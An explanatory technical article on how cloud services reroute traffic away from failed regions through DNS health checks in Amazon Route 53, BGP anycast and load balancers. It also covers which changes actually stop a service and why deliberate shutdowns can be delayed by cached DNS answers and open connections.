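# How cloud traffic is rerouted away from a failed region, and what must be switched off to stop it

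## How a request reaches a cloud region

Large online services run in several cloud regions. A region is a group of data centres in one area that a cloud provider runs as a unit. When one region stops answering requests, other systems send its users to the regions that still work, often within minutes. Engineers built these systems to keep services running through fires, storms and power cuts. The systems also make a service harder to shut down deliberately, because switching off the machines in one place may only move the work to another.

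Some operators test this by switching off their own data centres. Facebook (now Meta) shut down a whole data centre, with a load of some tens of megawatts, for a day in 2014, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Facebook Turned Off Entire Data Center to Test Resiliency* (2014). The first drills went badly for the engineers, though users did not notice, Data Center Knowledge (2016) reported. By 2026 the company was cutting power to large production regions without preparing them, and its engineers began to steer work away only after a delay typical of a real incident. Meta's *Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) notes that these tests had mostly covered storage and databases, and that regions with live user traffic had not yet been tested.

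Better evidence about live users comes from Uber, a ride-hailing company that runs in two regions. On 26 January 2026 it moved traffic out of one of them for about 17 hours. *Uber's Failover Architecture* (Bansal, Chabbi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the availability of core trips in the 100 largest cities stayed at 99.97%, the same as before the move. Riders did not have to change anything on their phones, because nearly every step between a phone and a server allows a different destination.

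### From a name to an address

When someone opens an app that connects to example.com, the phone first needs a numerical address, which it gets from the Domain Name System (DNS). It sends the name to a resolver, a server that looks up names for many users and keeps the answers for a while. If the resolver has no recent answer, it queries an authoritative server, which holds the service's own records. People call both machines "DNS servers", so *DNS Terminology* (2024), from the internet standards body IETF, notes that the term needs context. The owner of example.com controls the authoritative server but not the resolver.

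The reply contains one or more addresses and a time to live (TTL), the number of seconds for which the resolver may reuse it. The choice of addresses is the owner's first chance to steer traffic. *Deployment Archetypes for Cloud Applications* (Berenberg and Calder, 2021), a survey by two Google engineers, describes several policies: rotating through the addresses, choosing the region nearest the user, or handing out addresses by weight. If three regions have weights of 50, 25 and 25 per cent and the largest is lost, each of the other two appears in half of the answers.

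DNS steers traffic only roughly. Google's *Load Balancing at the Frontend* points out that the authoritative server normally receives the resolver's address, not the user's, and that a single reply may reach one person or many thousands. The owner cannot recall a reply, so the resolver keeps giving out the old address until the TTL expires, and some resolvers ignore the TTL and keep the address longer. Berenberg and Calder cite figures showing that three quarters of TTLs are five minutes and the rest are longer, some of them hours or days.

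### From the address to a server

The phone now sends packets to the address across several networks. Those networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other which blocks of addresses, called prefixes, they can reach. A network that can no longer deliver to a prefix sends a route withdrawal, and its neighbours switch to another path if they have one.

Another path exists only if more than one site announces the prefix. In unicast, one site announces it, so if that site fails, its address stops working and users have to wait for a new DNS answer. In anycast, many sites announce the same prefix, and routing carries each packet to one that is close in network terms. When one site withdraws its route, packets for the same address arrive at another. Barry (2022), in a conference talk for reliability engineers, credits DNS steering with stability, since a client stays with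 one location until the answer changes. With anycast, however, a change in routes can send the packets of a half-finished download to a site that has no record of the connection, so the connection breaks. Google's *Managing Load* describes a remedy in which the site that receives a stray packet forwards it to the site nearest the user.

At the site, the address usually belongs to a group of machines behind a load balancer, which accepts requests and passes them to backends, the servers that do the work. In Google's version, a router first sends each packet to any one of a pool of load-balancing machines called Maglev. The machine computes a hash, a number derived from the packet's source, destination and protocol, and looks it up in a table of recent connections. If it finds a match and the chosen server is still healthy, the packet goes to the same server as earlier packets in that connection.

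Google's balancer picks a server for each new connection by consistent hashing, a method that keeps most assignments the same when the list of servers changes, so losing one machine disturbs few users of the others. A simpler rule would divide the hash by the number of servers and use the remainder to select one, but when a server failed, nearly all the remainders would change. If ten servers became nine, only about one connection in ten would keep its old server.

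The server that Maglev selects is a front end. It decrypts the request, reads the path (such as /video in example.com/video), and decides which service should handle it, then re-encrypts the request and sends it to a backend. Google places front ends near users and keeps connections open to backends deeper in its network. With a global load balancer, users everywhere connect to one address, and the backends behind it can be in any region.

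DNS, routing and load balancers make up the directing layer, which decides where a request goes before a backend answers it. Each of the three can redirect traffic. Roughly, a new DNS answer takes minutes to reach most users, a new route takes seconds to a few minutes to spread, and a load balancer can redirect the next request within seconds of a failed check.

### Health checks, failover and drains

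Most failures affect only part of a region. Providers divide regions into availability zones. *Availability Zones*, from Amazon's cloud business Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines a zone as one or more data centres with their own power and network connections. Zones in one region are up to about 100 km apart. This distance should keep a single flood or fire from disabling two of them, and databases can still copy each change between zones within milliseconds. According to Google Cloud's *Architecting disaster recovery for cloud infrastructure outages*, infrastructure failures are usually confined to one zone. When they are, a service spread over several zones can keep running in the same region.

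The directing layer depends on health checks for both zones and regions. These are repeated automatic tests of whether a server or region answers properly. A load balancer or DNS service sends a small request at intervals and marks the location as unhealthy after several consecutive failures. Defining a proper answer is hard, because a region with a working front end and a broken database may respond promptly but be useless to its users. Berenberg and Calder offer two solutions. Each layer can report failure to the layer above until the front end fails its own check, or a separate observer can collect the state of all the layers and report a single health status.

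DNS steers traffic by whole domain name, so one failed service can affect others that share its name. If the video service under example.com fails in one region, the combined health check for that name fails too, and DNS also directs traffic for the news and shopping pages away from the region. In a gray failure, a service is partly broken but still passes its checks. Bansal and colleagues report that Uber moves traffic out of a region as soon as it detects a gray failure, without waiting for a full outage.

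Failover is the automatic redirection of traffic from a failed location to a working one, and failback is the return. Some failovers are only partly automatic. Uber deliberately keeps a person involved in the decision because moving half the company's traffic is complicated and expensive, but software carries out the move. An operator also starts the failback, and traffic returns city by city.

A drain is the deliberate removal of traffic from a location that still works, at least in part. *(Almost) Fail & Tell* (Lopreiato, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Meta where a faulty update made the scheduling software in one data centre stop running jobs, including a storage system the scheduler needed. The scheduler then could not restart anything, including itself. Engineers drained user traffic to other data centres, which limited most users to a short outage and let the engineers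 work on the repair without user traffic at the affected site.

Drain and failover often use the same signal. Google can make a backend fail its health checks on purpose while it finishes the requests it already has. The front ends then stop sending it new requests, as they would if it had crashed. A region that its owner shuts on purpose fails the same checks as one that has burned down, so the directing layer treats them alike.

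### Control plane and data plane

Engineers separate the data plane, which handles routine work such as answering DNS queries, running health checks and forwarding packets, from the control plane, which creates, changes and deletes resources. To start a virtual server, for example, the control plane has to find a physical machine with room, allocate a network connection, prepare a disk, issue credentials and add security rules, according to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*. AWS argues that this complexity makes control planes statistically more likely to fail. It gives no failure counts, but the reasoning seems sound.

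So a failover should need only the data plane. Amazon's DNS service, Route 53, has its control plane in Northern Virginia, but its authoritative servers run in more than 200 locations and in every AWS region. AWS's *Edge network global service guidance* explains that if Virginia fails, customers may be unable to edit their records, but the servers continue to answer queries, run health checks and redirect traffic according to the results. The same guidance advises against any recovery plan that involves editing a DNS record during the emergency, so customers should enter the standby address and its health check beforehand. AWS's *Enabling accelerated recovery for managing public DNS records* describes a newer option that moves control of those records to Oregon within 60 minutes if Virginia has a long outage. An hour is too long for most failovers, so the advice still holds.

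AWS calls a design statically stable if it keeps working, without any change, while something it depends on is impaired. AWS's *Static stability using Availability Zones* describes how the physical machine under each virtual server keeps a local copy of the information it needs to route packets. If the control plane fails, the machine misses updates but keeps routing packets. This makes a service harder to stop, because disabling the control plane leaves the last settings in force, including those that determine where the directing layer sends traffic when a region fails, and removes the ordinary means of changing them.

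### What has to exist before the failure

Redirected requests need a running copy of the service, with its data and enough spare capacity for the extra users. If *n* equal sites must together survive the loss of any one at peak load, each must be able to carry 1/(*n* − 1) of the peak, so the total capacity must be *n*/(*n* − 1) times the peak. Two regions therefore need twice the peak capacity, and three zones need 1.5 times, which matches the 50 per cent surplus that AWS describes for its own services.

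For years, Uber paid for twice the capacity its normal load required. Its processors averaged about 20% use, and peak-time failovers of most of its traffic took up fewer than 20 hours a year. Renting the extra capacity in an emergency would be cheaper, but Uber would need several hundred thousand to a million processor cores within seconds or minutes, and Bansal and colleagues found that no large cloud provider can guarantee that. They instead let less important services use the spare capacity and evict them when a failover begins. This design lowers the capacity required from 2 times to 1.3 times the normal load, and at the time of writing it had removed about one million of four million cores. In the January failover, replacement capacity for the services that had to move was ready in about eight minutes, while the least urgent services stayed off until the failover ended.

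Meta also keeps enough spare capacity to cope with losing one region. Meta (2023) describes handling the loss of two by switching off non-essential features, delaying background work and, as a last resort, dropping requests.

Data is harder to move than capacity. Copying each change to a distant region before confirming it slows every write, so many services confirm first and copy afterwards. If a region then fails suddenly, any changes not yet copied are lost, at least until the region returns. The file-storage company Dropbox accepted this risk for part of its data and planned around disasters that give some warning. *That time we unplugged a data center to test our disaster readiness* (Hardson-Hurley, Delinger and Pham, 2022) describes how Dropbox physically disconnected its San Jose data centre from its network in November 2021 and stayed up. The test is good evidence that Dropbox could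 run without San Jose, but weak evidence about losing it without notice, because Dropbox had moved the traffic out first.

Google Cloud advises its customers to work out what would happen if a zone or region failed for 1, 5, 10 or 30 minutes. Someone who wants to stop a service can ask much the same about each part of the system, to learn how the system would respond if that part were switched off. Switching off a larger part does not necessarily have a larger effect. Before its San Jose test, Dropbox rehearsed in Dallas, where it had two buildings. When the team unplugged one, availability began to fall for users around the world, and they ended the test after about four minutes. Servers in the other building relied on machines in the unplugged one and kept accepting requests they could no longer complete. A few weeks later, the team drained the local services, unplugged both buildings for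 half an hour, and saw no effect on availability.

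## Amazon Route 53: failover by DNS health check

Route 53, Amazon's DNS service, can move users out of a failed region without anyone editing a DNS record. Suppose a company runs example.com in Ohio and Ireland. It enters both addresses in Route 53 beforehand and attaches a health check to each. Route 53 then normally gives out an address only while its region passes the checks, but there are exceptions that matter to anyone who wants to turn the service off.

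### Testing a region from many places

Route 53 has health checkers around the world. The company chooses which locations take part and whether each checker tests every 10 or 30 seconds. According to AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 determines whether a health check is healthy*, checkers in different data centres do not coordinate, so a server may receive several tests in one second and then none for several seconds. A checker that gets no answer does not try again until its next scheduled test. AWS's *Doing Constant Work to Avoid Failures* explains that immediate retries would add to the checkers' work whenever a large share of their targets failed at once.

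To pass a web server check, a server must accept a connection within four seconds and return a success or redirect code within two more. A simpler check requires only a connection within ten seconds, so a server that accepts connections and then returns errors would pass. For a stricter check, the company can specify text that must appear in the first 5,120 bytes of the page, and the page must arrive within a further two seconds. If the company writes a test page that prints "ready" only after a successful database query, this check would catch a region whose front end works while its database is down. The checkers do not validate security certificates, so a region with an expired certificate could pass every check even though browsers would warn users away from it.

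The company also sets the failure threshold, for example three failures in a row, at which a checker reports the server as unhealthy. Route 53 treats the server as healthy until a new health check has produced enough results.

A region usually contains many servers, so the company may want a health check that depends on how many of them work. It can create a parent health check that passes if enough of up to 255 other checks pass. A check can also use a measurement from CloudWatch, Amazon's monitoring service, such as the number of working machines behind a load balancer. Either kind of check could serve as the separate observer that Berenberg and Calder propose.

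### The 18% rule

Route 53 treats a server as healthy if more than 18% of its checkers report it healthy. With 20 checkers, the server needs at least four healthy reports (20%), because three would be only 15%. It can therefore stay in the DNS answers even when the other 16 checkers cannot reach it.

AWS set the figure this low so that a working server stays in service when a network fault, such as a broken cable, cuts it off from some of the checkers. The figure is still high enough that checkers in more than one region must report the server healthy. AWS says it may change the value later.

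Under this rule, Route 53 may keep giving out a region's address to people who cannot reach it, if the region is unreachable for most of the world but still answers nearby checkers. Google's Cloud DNS moves traffic after a smaller share of checks fail. Google Cloud's *Failover for global external Application Load Balancers* says that it tests from three regions and moves traffic when the checks from two of them fail. Route 53 would still consider the server healthy if the checks from one of the three regions succeeded, assuming each region had the same number of checkers.

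Health checkers in every region send their results to all Route 53 locations, but when large parts of the internet lose contact with each other, each location may receive only some of the results, usually from the closest regions. AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 averts failover problems* gives the example of South America losing its links to other continents. Route 53's DNS servers in São Paulo might still receive reports that a server in São Paulo is healthy, while those in Ohio receive reports that it is unhealthy and stop giving out its address. Two people who look up the same name at the same moment can then get different answers. This is mostly useful, since someone whose query arrives in Ohio probably could not have reached São Paulo anyway.

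### From test results to a DNS answer

Route 53 does not edit DNS records to remove an address when its health check fails or to restore it when the check passes. The Amazon engineer MacCárthaigh (2023) explains why in *Standing on the shoulders of giants*. One health check may belong to hundreds of records, and a power cut in one availability zone could make tens of thousands of checks fail together. If it edited the records, Route 53 might then have to make millions of changes during the emergency, and the last of them would come late.

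The health checkers continuously send their results to machines called aggregators, which apply the rules for deciding whether a target is healthy. Every few seconds, the aggregators send a table of all the statuses to the DNS servers, which keep it in memory. When a query arrives, the DNS server finds all the possible answers for the name and checks them against the table.

Health checkers send the same amount of data whether everything works or half of it has failed. A checker with 10 health checks to perform might still send 10,000 results, 9,990 of them dummies, because 10,000 is the most it could ever have to send. This design once limited the damage from a fault in Route 53 itself, when a checker sent large numbers of unexpected messages. These slowed the aggregators, but the aggregators skipped some of them, and detecting failures took only a couple of seconds longer.

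AWS's *How Amazon Route 53 chooses records when health checking is configured* describes how the DNS server picks its answer. The server first selects a record by the domain owner's routing policy, for example at random in proportion to weight. If the record's health check is passing, the server returns the record's address. If not, it selects again until it finds a healthy record. The owner can give a standby region's record a weight of zero, so that Route 53 considers it only when every record with a positive weight is unhealthy.

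Another policy uses a primary and a secondary record. If example.com has Ohio as primary and Ireland as secondary, Route 53 gives everyone the Ohio address while Ohio is healthy, and the Ireland address when only Ireland is healthy. The secondary record does not need a health check, but Route 53 always treats a record without one as healthy. If Ireland has no health check and both regions fail, Route 53 sends everyone to Ireland.

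### How long failover takes

Google Cloud gives a formula for the longest outage its customers should expect when they use DNS as a fallback for its global load balancer:

outage = TTL + check interval × failure threshold

The same formula can be used for Route 53, which has the same three quantities. For example, with a TTL of 60 seconds, a test every 10 seconds and a threshold of three consecutive failures, the worst case is that Ohio fails just after passing a test. The third failed test then comes 30 seconds later. A resolver that fetched the Ohio address just before Route 53 changed its answer may keep it for another 60 seconds. The total is 60 + 10 × 3 = 90 seconds. With a TTL of 300 seconds and a test every 30 seconds, it is 300 + 30 × 3 = 390 seconds, or six and a half minutes.

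Route 53 takes slightly longer than this because the last failed test can take up to six seconds to time out, and the new status takes a few seconds to reach the DNS servers. Safer figures are therefore 100 and 400 seconds.

Many users will wait less than this. If resolvers renew their answers as soon as these expire, and the expiry times are evenly spread, the share of resolvers with the old address falls at a steady rate once Route 53 has detected the failure. Half of them have the new address after half the TTL. In the two examples, this happens about 60 and 240 seconds after the region fails.

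The TTL makes up most of the total in both cases, and the owner can shorten it. Google Cloud advises 30 to 60 seconds for failover. AWS's *Best practices for routing control in ARC* gives 60 or 120 seconds as the common choice. A shorter TTL causes more frequent lookups, each of which can delay a user slightly.

Many popular services use longer TTLs. *From req/res to pub/sub* (2025) reports that in lookups of the 10,000 most popular domain names on a June 2025 list, address TTLs clustered at 20, 60, 300, 600, 1,200 and 3,600 seconds. With a TTL of 3,600 seconds, a test every 30 seconds and a threshold of three, the formula gives 3,690 seconds, or just over an hour.

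### Clients that keep an expired address

The formula assumes that everyone discards a DNS answer when its TTL runs out, but not everyone does. *The Best of Both Worlds* (Zhu, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) cites data showing that many connections began after the DNS answer behind them had expired, at a median of 890 seconds (almost 15 minutes) past expiry.

The figure comes from *Putting DNS in Context* (Allman, 2020). Allman recorded a week of traffic in February 2019 from about 100 homes near Case Western Reserve University, and matched each of 11.2 million connections with the DNS lookup that most probably supplied its address. About 43% of the connections reused an answer that a device or home router had used before, and 22% of those answers had expired. The median of 890 seconds applies only to connections that used expired answers. A tenth of these came nearly 19,000 seconds (over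 five hours) or more after expiry.

Adding 890 seconds to the formula would not give the length of a typical outage, because by Allman's figures only about one connection in ten used an expired answer, even counting connections whose addresses browsers had looked up in advance. The sample was small, and roughly half of the homes were student rentals. Most of the old addresses presumably still worked, so nothing prompted the software to look them up again. After a region fails, some programs will repeat the lookup when they cannot connect, while others will keep trying the old address. Allman's data cannot show how many would do each. Zhu and colleagues did not measure DNS failover either, because their test network hosted no popular service whose addresses resolvers around the world would have stored.

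A newer study, *TTL Violation of DNS Resolvers in the Wild* (Bhowmick, Ashiq and colleagues, 2023), tested whether resolvers keep giving out an address after its TTL has run out. The researchers sent web requests through about 275,000 home devices in 220 countries. Each device looked up a name that nobody had used before, and the researchers' own DNS server gave every resolver a different address for it. After the TTL had run out, the researchers changed the address and had the same device fetch the page again. If the request arrived at the old address, that address identified the resolver that had supplied it.

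With a TTL of one minute, 8.74% of the resolvers kept the old answer too long, compared with 6.53% at five minutes and 0.31% at one hour. Every resolver that extended a longer TTL also extended the shorter ones, which strongly suggested to the researchers that some resolvers apply a minimum. A resolver with a ten-minute minimum, for example, would extend a TTL of one minute but not one of an hour. Cutting the company's TTL from 60 seconds to 20 would not speed up failover for that resolver's users.

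These resolvers are more common in some countries than in others. In Russia, 15% of about 57,000 tested devices received expired answers from a resolver that extended the TTL, and in China 62% of about 2,400 did. Resolvers of large internet providers, including China Telecom and Rostelecom, were among those that sent expired answers to every device tested. A company with many customers on such a network can expect failover there to take longer than it would under the company's own settings.

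Other studies that Bhowmick and colleagues review report a wide range of results. RIPE Labs found that 4.1% of the resolvers it measured lengthened the TTL. An earlier study by Flavel and colleagues found that 2% of users still relied on a DNS answer 15 minutes after receiving it, although its TTL was 20 seconds. The second figure is probably the most useful for planning because it counts users. It suggests that a few users will keep using the old address long after most have moved.

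Some of the delay occurs on the user's side, where no resolver can control it. According to AWS's *Route 53 request routing*, the operating system, the virtual machine and the application may also store an address, each under its own rules.

### Stale answers on purpose

Some resolvers deliberately keep expired answers. The internet standard *Serving Stale Data to Improve DNS Resiliency* (RFC 8767, by Lawrence, Kumari and Sood) allows a resolver to use an expired answer when it cannot get a new one. The rationale is that the address has usually not changed, so an old answer is better than none.

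In the standard's example method, a resolver with an expired answer first tries to renew it. If it has no result after 1.8 seconds, just before many clients would give up, it sends the old answer with a new TTL of 30 seconds and keeps trying in the background. It contacts failing authoritative servers at most once every 30 seconds. The standard suggests a limit of one to three days for keeping an answer past its expiry. Akamai, which delivers web content from servers around the world, has used the method since 2011, and widely used resolver programs such as BIND and Unbound offer it as an option.

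An ordinary Route 53 failover does not trigger this behaviour, because Route 53's servers still respond, giving the Irish address instead of the Ohio one. But if someone tried to stop a service by disabling its authoritative DNS servers, resolvers that follow the standard could keep sending users to the old addresses for up to three days. The service would keep working for those users if its machines were still running.

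Under the standard, a resolver must replace an old answer when it receives an authoritative reply that is either normal or NXDOMAIN, the code for a name that does not exist. Other error codes count as a failure to renew, so the resolver can keep using the old answer. During the drafting, some people suggested that a "Refused" reply from every authoritative server should count as an instruction to take the name down. Lawrence and colleagues left this to the makers of resolvers because a temporary configuration mistake can produce the same code, and they call "Refused" a poor way to take a name down on purpose.

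### Connections that are already open

A Route 53 DNS change affects only new connections. An app already connected to Ohio can keep sending requests there after the change. AWS's application load balancers let a client keep a connection for 3,600 seconds by default, and AWS suggests lowering this, for example to 300 seconds, to suit the customer's target recovery time.

When a region loses power, its connections break and clients have to make new ones. In a drain, the servers still work, so with the default setting a busy client can stay connected for up to an hour after the DNS servers stop giving out the address. A deliberate shutdown by DNS can be delayed in the same way unless someone also closes the connections.

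### When every region fails its checks

If all the records for a name are unhealthy, Route 53 treats them all as healthy and picks one by the usual policy. AWS calls this the mode of last resort. A server marked unhealthy may still work, since the health check itself may be wrong, and an answer that might work is better for users than no answer. With a primary and a secondary record, Route 53 returns the primary when both are unhealthy.

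The rule also limits the effects of overload. Suppose three servers share the traffic and one becomes too busy to answer its health checks. Route 53 moves its share to the other two, which may then become overloaded and fail as well. If they do, last-resort mode makes Route 53 spread the traffic over all three again, instead of leaving the name with no address.

In a test described in *How can I troubleshoot issues with my weighted routing policy*, AWS gave three records weights of 20, 50 and 70, made all their health checks fail, and sent 10,000 queries. Route 53 answered every query. It returned the three records 1,446, 3,554 and 5,000 times, close to the 1,429, 3,571 and 5,000 expected from their weights if they were healthy. It never returned a fourth record, which had a weight of zero.

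Health checks can therefore move users between regions, but they cannot switch a service off. If the operators of example.com block the health checkers in both regions but still admit users, both checks fail and Route 53 keeps giving out addresses. Users notice no difference if the two records have equal weights. If the operators instead shut down all the servers, Route 53 still gives out addresses, and the service is off only because no server answers at them. As soon as one region starts up and passes its checks, Route 53 automatically directs users to it.

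Last-resort mode works differently when records form a tree. A company may have one group of records for Europe and another for America, each with a higher-level record that points to the group and is set to follow its health. If every European record fails, Route 53 marks the European branch as unhealthy and uses the American one. An operator can therefore take the European group out of service by making all its checks fail, provided that something healthy remains elsewhere.

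### Disabling, inverting and deleting a check

According to AWS's *Disabling or enabling health checks* (2025), Route 53 treats a disabled health check as always healthy and continues to send traffic. An operator therefore can't empty a region by disabling its health check, and if the region had been failing, doing so would bring users back to it.

To stop traffic to a region, AWS directs customers to the "invert" setting, which makes Route 53 treat a passing region as unhealthy and a failing one as healthy. If Ohio crashes while its check is inverted, Route 53 starts sending users there. An operator can avoid this by also disabling the check, because a disabled check always counts as healthy, and inverting it makes it always count as unhealthy. AWS recommends this combination to customers who want to prevent automatic failback until they have confirmed that a repaired region is ready.

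Route 53 also lets customers delete a health check that is still attached to a record. AWS's *Updating or deleting health checks when DNS failover is configured* warns that nobody can predict the status Route 53 will then use for the record. If the customer also removes the check from the record, Route 53 always treats the record as healthy.

| Change to Ohio's health check | Status that Route 53 uses | Traffic to Ohio |
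|---|---|---|
| Disable | Always healthy | Continues, or returns if Ohio was failing |
| Invert | Opposite of the test result | Stops while Ohio works, may start if it fails |
| Disable and invert | Always unhealthy | Stops if another record is healthy |
| Delete, with the record unchanged | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |
| Remove from the record | Always healthy | Continues, or returns if Ohio was failing |

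None of these changes stops the whole service. If the operator disables and inverts the health checks for both regions, Route 53 treats every record as unhealthy and enters last-resort mode.

### Routing controls

These changes are also awkward to make during an emergency, because they depend on Route 53's control plane in Northern Virginia. For such cases, Amazon's Application Recovery Controller (ARC) offers separate manual switches called routing controls. Each switch has its own Route 53 health check, which doesn't test a server. When an operator turns the switch off, ARC marks the check as unhealthy, and Route 53 stops giving out the address that depends on it. To move everyone from Ohio to Ireland, the operator turns the Ohio switch off and the Ireland switch on.

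Amazon designed the switches to keep working during a regional failure. AWS's *Routing control components* describes a cluster of five endpoints, each in a different region, that accept commands to change a switch. AWS regularly takes endpoints down for maintenance, so operators should try one after another until they connect. At least three of the five are always available, according to AWS's *Getting and updating routing control states using the ARC API (recommended)*. AWS advises operators to send commands directly to these endpoints rather than rely on its web console, and to keep dedicated long-lived credentials in a physical safe or a secure digital store in case the usual sign-in system is down.

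A switch still works through DNS, so everything above about TTLs, expired answers and open connections applies to it. However, there is no wait for repeated tests to fail.

Customers can add safety rules that restrict how the switches are set. AWS's *Creating safety rules for routing control* describes two types. One, the assertion rule, can require that at least one switch in a group stays on. If an operator has turned Ohio off and then tries to turn Ireland off too, ARC blocks the change. AWS recommends such a rule because someone moving traffic in a hurry may turn one region off and forget to turn the other on.

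A gating rule makes one switch control whether operators and programs can change the others. Turning that switch off freezes the others where they are, so if Ohio and Ireland are on at that moment, both continue to receive users. AWS compares the rule to a master on-off switch, which could mislead someone looking for a way to stop the service.

Operators can override both types of rule. When a rule blocks a change, the error message contains the rule's identifier. AWS's *Overriding safety rules to reroute traffic* explains that the operator can bypass the rule by repeating the command with that identifier. If several rules apply, the operator may have to do this for each one. Safety rules therefore protect against accidents, but they don't prevent an authorised person from deliberately turning off the last region.

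Even then, the service does not stop. AWS's *UpdateRoutingControlState* defines "off" as the state in which no traffic flows to a location, but this holds only while Route 53 has another healthy record to use. When every switch is off, every record is unhealthy, and Route 53 returns to last-resort mode. AWS calls this a fail-open scenario and gives it as a reason for using an assertion rule. The refusal to turn off the last region therefore takes away less control than it seems to, because turning that region off would not have shut the service down.

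### The DNS change that stops new users

To turn new users away, the owner has to make the authoritative servers give a definite reply without a usable address. In Route 53, this means deleting every address record for example.com, both IPv4 and IPv6, including those for any standby with a weight of zero. A resolver that looks up the name will then receive a reply that the name either does not exist or has no address. Either reply replaces an older answer, even in a resolver that follows RFC 8767. In October 2025, an accidentally emptied record turned new users away from one of Amazon's own services while its servers were still running.

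The owner could also change the delegation, the entry in the parent domain (here .com) that points resolvers to the authoritative servers. Lawrence and colleagues regard both this and an NXDOMAIN reply as better ways to take down a name than "Refused". Switching off the authoritative servers is worse than either, because resolvers may then keep using the answers they have cached.

Unlike failover, deleting the records requires a working control plane. During a long outage in Northern Virginia, control moves to Oregon, but The Stack notes that this helps only owners who turned that option on beforehand. Resolvers also store negative replies, so some users would remain cut off for a while after the owner restored the records.

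Some users could still reach the servers after the deletion. Those whose resolvers hold an unexpired answer can keep connecting for up to the full TTL, which may be 60 seconds or an hour. Others use a resolver, device or program that keeps expired answers, and a few of them could keep connecting for hours. Anyone with an open connection can stay until it closes. A second name that points to the same servers would also keep working, because the owner deleted only the records for example.com.

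The DNS change would not affect software that never uses DNS. In Allman's week of household traffic, 7.2% of connections involved no DNS lookup. Most of these looked like file-sharing between individual computers, which get each other's addresses in other ways. Nearly all the rest seemed to come from small devices with an address written into their software. Allman counted more than 23,000 failed attempts to reach one public time server that had shut down, apparently by devices from the manufacturer TP-Link. A client with a built-in address for the Ohio servers can connect as long as those servers run and the networks in between have a route to them.

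## Anycast: experiments in withdrawing one site

If Ohio withdraws its prefix from BGP, even clients with a hard-coded address can no longer reach Ohio. With anycast, their packets go to another site. *Anycast Agility* (2020) notes that this keeps a service available while one site is down for maintenance.

### Why a single site is slow to disappear

A BGP router has only the routes its neighbours have announced, not a full map of the internet. Each route lists the networks along the way. The router rejects any route that already lists its own network, because packets on that route would travel in a circle.

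After a site withdraws a prefix, other networks may switch to routes that no longer work before giving up, which engineers call path hunting. Suppose only Ohio announces the prefix, and it connects to network A. Networks B and C connect to A and to each other. When Ohio withdraws the prefix, A passes the withdrawal to B and C. But B still has a route through C, which runs from C to A to Ohio, so B switches to it and announces the new route with a list of the networks along it. C does the same with its old route through B. Neither route works any longer, but B and C each drop theirs only after receiving the other's new announcement and finding themselves in the list.

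With three networks, path hunting ends after one round, but the internet has many more paths to try. *Delayed Internet Routing Convergence* (Labovitz, Ahuja and colleagues, 2001) calculates that the number of states the routers could pass through grows with the factorial of the number of networks, though it describes this worst case as unlikely in practice. Each round also takes time, because routers pause between announcements about the same prefix. Cloudflare's *BGP zombies and excessive path hunting* (2025) gives 30 seconds as the recommended pause for announcements between networks. Withdrawals are exempt, so engineers used to expect them to spread faster than announcements. However, path hunting makes routers announce dead routes, and those announcements have to wait.

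Over two years, Labovitz and colleagues introduced more than 250,000 routing faults through five large internet providers. Failover to another path took three minutes on average, and some faults caused route changes for up to 15 minutes. Packet loss rose by a factor of 30 while the routes settled. In some tests, the prefix had a short main route and a backup that the researchers had artificially lengthened. When the main route was lost, routing took about as long to settle as when the only route was lost. The routers probably tried routes that no longer worked before the backup because those routes looked shorter.

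With anycast, B may already have a route to Ireland. If so, it can switch to that route and announce it to C, which can end the hunt early. Zhu and colleagues attribute the speed of anycast failover to such routes, which some routers learn before the site fails.

A similar delay occurs inside a single network, where routers may drop packets until they learn a backup route. Some networks use route reflectors, central routers that pass routes to the others. *The Effects of iBGP Convergence* (2025) found that using reflectors roughly doubled the interruption compared with having all routers exchange routes directly. After a withdrawal, the reflectors first advertised the outdated routes they had received from each other.

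### Nine sites on the PEERING testbed

In 2022, Zhu and colleagues measured anycast failover on PEERING, a research testbed whose sites exchange routes and traffic with real networks. They used it to imitate a small content delivery network (CDN), a service that answers users from many sites. Their CDN had two sites in Seattle and one each in Amsterdam, Athens, Belo Horizonte, Boston, Atlanta, Salt Lake City and Madison.

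In each test, the researchers announced a prefix, waited an hour for the routes to settle, and then simulated a failure by withdrawing all of one site's announcements. For each site, they chose 50,000 internet addresses as targets, all within a 50-millisecond round trip of the site. Together, the targets belonged to more than 20,000 networks.

The researchers then sent each target a ping, a small message that asks for a reply, about every 1.5 seconds for ten minutes. They sent the pings from a site that was still working but gave a return address in the test prefix, so each reply went wherever routing sent traffic for that prefix. The site that received the reply recorded the time.

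After withdrawing a site, the researchers measured the time until a target's first reply arrived at another site (the reconnection time) and the time until the target stopped changing sites or losing contact (the failover time). Between those two points, most targets changed sites once or twice but usually stayed reachable, so mainly long-lived connections were at risk of breaking.

The median failover time was about 8 seconds with anycast and about 10 seconds with reactive-anycast, a method the researchers designed in which the other sites announce the prefix only after the first one fails. The two-second difference is hardly more than the interval between pings. The paper also gives about 10 seconds as the median reconnection time, which should be shorter than the failover time, so both figures are best read as roughly ten seconds.

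For comparison, the researchers looked for cases in which very large content and cloud companies had withdrawn a unicast prefix. They used records from route collectors, which store the BGP messages they receive from many networks. The routes took a median of about 100 seconds to settle, 400 seconds at the 90th percentile and more than ten minutes in the slowest cases. These times are not directly comparable with the 8 seconds, because they measure the time until routers stopped sending updates, not until packets reached a working site. But the gap is large, and path hunting explains it well.

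Nine sites are few compared with a commercial CDN, and PEERING relies partly on universities, whose connections differ from those of a large company. To check whether the results would apply to larger services, the researchers also withdrew unicast prefixes from PEERING, and the routes took about as long to settle as those of the large companies. New anycast announcements also spread at similar speeds from PEERING and from other networks, with a median below 10 seconds. The measured times are therefore probably about right for larger services, though neither check involved a commercial CDN losing a site.

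### Keeping a choice of site

Some services don't use anycast, despite its quick failover, because it lets other networks choose the site, and they may choose badly. *Anycast Performance in Context* (Liang, 2026) cites measurements from Microsoft's search engine Bing in which anycast sent about 20% of clients to a site that was not the best for them. A CDN can avoid this by giving each site its own prefix and using DNS to direct users, but then failover is slow, as it is with unicast. Zhu and colleagues looked for ways to let the CDN control the choice of site and still fail over quickly.

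With reactive-anycast, only Ohio normally announces its prefix. If Ohio fails, a monitoring system makes all the other sites announce the prefix at once. Users can reconnect before the new route reaches every network. A user's own network may still send packets along the old path, but as soon as its internet provider has the new route, the provider forwards them to a working site.

This method requires changing the routing settings of every site during an emergency, and one mistake could turn a local failure into a global outage. Zhu and colleagues suggest rehearsing the change with a test prefix at each site in turn.

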